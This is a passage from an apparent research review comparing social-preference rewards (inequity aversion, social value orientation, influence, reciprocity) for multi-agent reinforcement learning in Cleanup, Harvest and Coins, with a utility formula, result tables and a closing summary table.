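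The SocialJax scores still can't be compared with those published for Melting Pot. Melting Pot agents see images while SocialJax agents see a grid of symbols, and the code behind the published Melting Pot scores isn't public.

### Combining altruism and fairness

Partial sharing raises the total but doesn't ensure that agents divide it evenly. Wei and colleagues tried to achieve both a higher total and an even split by combining a weight on the other agents' returns with a preference for equality. They posted the study in July 2026, but it carries a 2022 conference date, and its most recent baseline is inequity aversion from 2018.

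Fines can make returns negative, and the original formula doesn't work with negative numbers. The researchers therefore calculate the utility of gains and losses separately:

u = (Σⱼ wⱼ·max(Rⱼ, 0)^ρ)^(1/ρ) − (Σⱼ wⱼ·max(−Rⱼ, 0)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As before, wⱼ is the weight on agent j's future return Rⱼ, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. In Cleanup with two agents, the best setting weighted an agent's own return at 0.3 and the other agent's at 0.7, with ρ = 0.2.

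If a pair has 25 points to divide, an agent with these settings has the highest utility when it gets about 6.4 and its partner gets 18.6. Both agents therefore have a reason to work for each other, but neither gains by giving everything away. With ρ = 1, an agent's utility would be highest if its partner got everything.

The main comparison used pairs of agents. The baselines were selfish agents, agents that learned from the pair's average reward, and inequity-averse agents. In the table, returns are total points per episode, and equality is measured on the paper's own scale from 0 to 1.

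| Reward | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality | Cleanup: runs where both cleaned | Harvest: return | Harvest: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 | 720 | 0.96 |
| Pair's average | 180 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 | 580 | 0.88 |
| Selfish | 120 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 | 490 | 0.99 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 430 | 0.93 |

In Cleanup, pairs with the combined preference took about 300 cleaning actions per episode and earned 1.03 points per action. Pairs with the average reward took about 280 and earned 0.64 points per action. Both agents cleaned in the combined-preference pairs, so both could also harvest for part of the episode, which may explain the difference in points.

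The advantage was smaller when cleaning attempts always worked. Both agents then cleaned in 6 of 10 runs with the combined preference and in 3 of 10 with inequity aversion.

The Harvest results are weaker evidence because Wei and colleagues trained each method with only one random seed. The selfish and inequity-averse pairs did well at first, then learned to strip the orchard. The combined preference avoided this decline but learned more slowly.

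In Harvest, the selfish pair used up its apples while remaining almost perfectly equal, with an equality of 0.99. A preference for equality therefore doesn't discourage overharvesting here, whereas an agent that gives weight to the other agent's future return has a reason to leave it some apples.

Wei and colleagues also varied the strength of the fairness preference, set by ρ, in groups of five. Changing ρ from 1 to −1 did not significantly change the decline. At ρ = −10, where the utility depends almost entirely on the poorest agent, the group did better but still overharvested. They conclude that fairness isn't enough to solve this dilemma.

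This test doesn't fully separate fairness from altruism. The agents in groups of five kept the same weight of 0.3 on their own return, so they were altruistic at every value of ρ and still overharvested. The evidence that altruism prevents overharvesting comes from groups of two, so the difference may have as much to do with group size as with the type of preference. The researchers list spurious reward as a limitation of their method, and that problem gets worse as groups grow.

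### Other tests with the same learning algorithm

Kong and colleagues also compared inequity aversion and influence in four games, using the same basic learning algorithm. Influence hardly raised the collective return in Coins or Cleanup, and inequity aversion never did better than LASE. But their version of Cleanup had no fining beam, so envious agents could not punish free-riders. Agents also had to walk onto waste to clean it, which made cleaning harder.

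*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) tested inequity aversion in SocialJax with four agents, two of which started closer to the apples. In Cleanup, the inequity-averse agents failed to learn to cooperate, and their equality score of 0.46 was slightly below the selfish agents' 0.48. In Harvest, they collected few apples but had the highest equality score of any method, 0.91, compared with 0.86 for selfish agents and 0.82 for agents with a common reward.

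Kim and Sycara's published formula for inequity aversion doesn't smooth the rewards. If they trained the agents with this formula, the poor result in Cleanup may reflect a weaker version of the method.

SVO did better in the five-agent Harvest tested in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024). Agents trained with SVO earned a higher total reward than agents trained on individual or collective rewards, and came second to those trained with the paper's own method. Each method had only three runs.

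Two comparisons of SVO and inequity aversion gave opposite results. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents true rewards and the same learning algorithm, agents with SVO collected more than inequity-averse agents in both Cleanup and Harvest. In *Fairness over Equality*, inequity-averse agents did better in the equal-player version of Coins. That study used an SVO target of 45°, while Mohamed and colleagues used the weighted form, so the difference may come from the version of SVO as much as from the game.

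### The four methods by type of dilemma

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. "No controlled comparison" means that no study covered here compares the method with another of the four in the same game and with the same learning algorithm.

| | Inequity aversion | Social value orientation | Influence | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward in a public goods dilemma (Cleanup) | Usually above selfish agents, but below SVO in a direct test | High at angles well above 45°; above influence in a direct test | Large gains in the original study, little or none in later ones | No controlled comparison |
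| Total reward in a commons dilemma (Harvest) | Envy helped in the original study; fines caused large losses in a later one | Above inequity aversion in a direct test; too much restraint at 90° | Large gains in the original study, none in a shorter later test | No controlled comparison |
| Total reward in a two-player dilemma (Coins) | Above SVO at 45° in a direct test | Good in SocialJax from 45° upward | Hardly above selfish agents | No controlled comparison |
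| Equality | Often high, even when the total is low | Poor when all agents are at 90°, better in mixed groups around 75° | No controlled comparison | No controlled comparison |
| Tuning burden | High: two weights, smoothing, and how many agents have each preference | Moderate: angles, plus a penalty weight and smoothing in the target form | High: size and timing of the bonus, measure of influence, and sometimes the number of influencers | High: size of the reward, or the threshold and length of punishment |
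| Strength of evidence | Moderate: several teams, with conflicting results | Moderate: several teams found gains at high angles | Weak to moderate: later tests were less favourable, and some were short or untuned | Weak for larger groups: most tests had two players |
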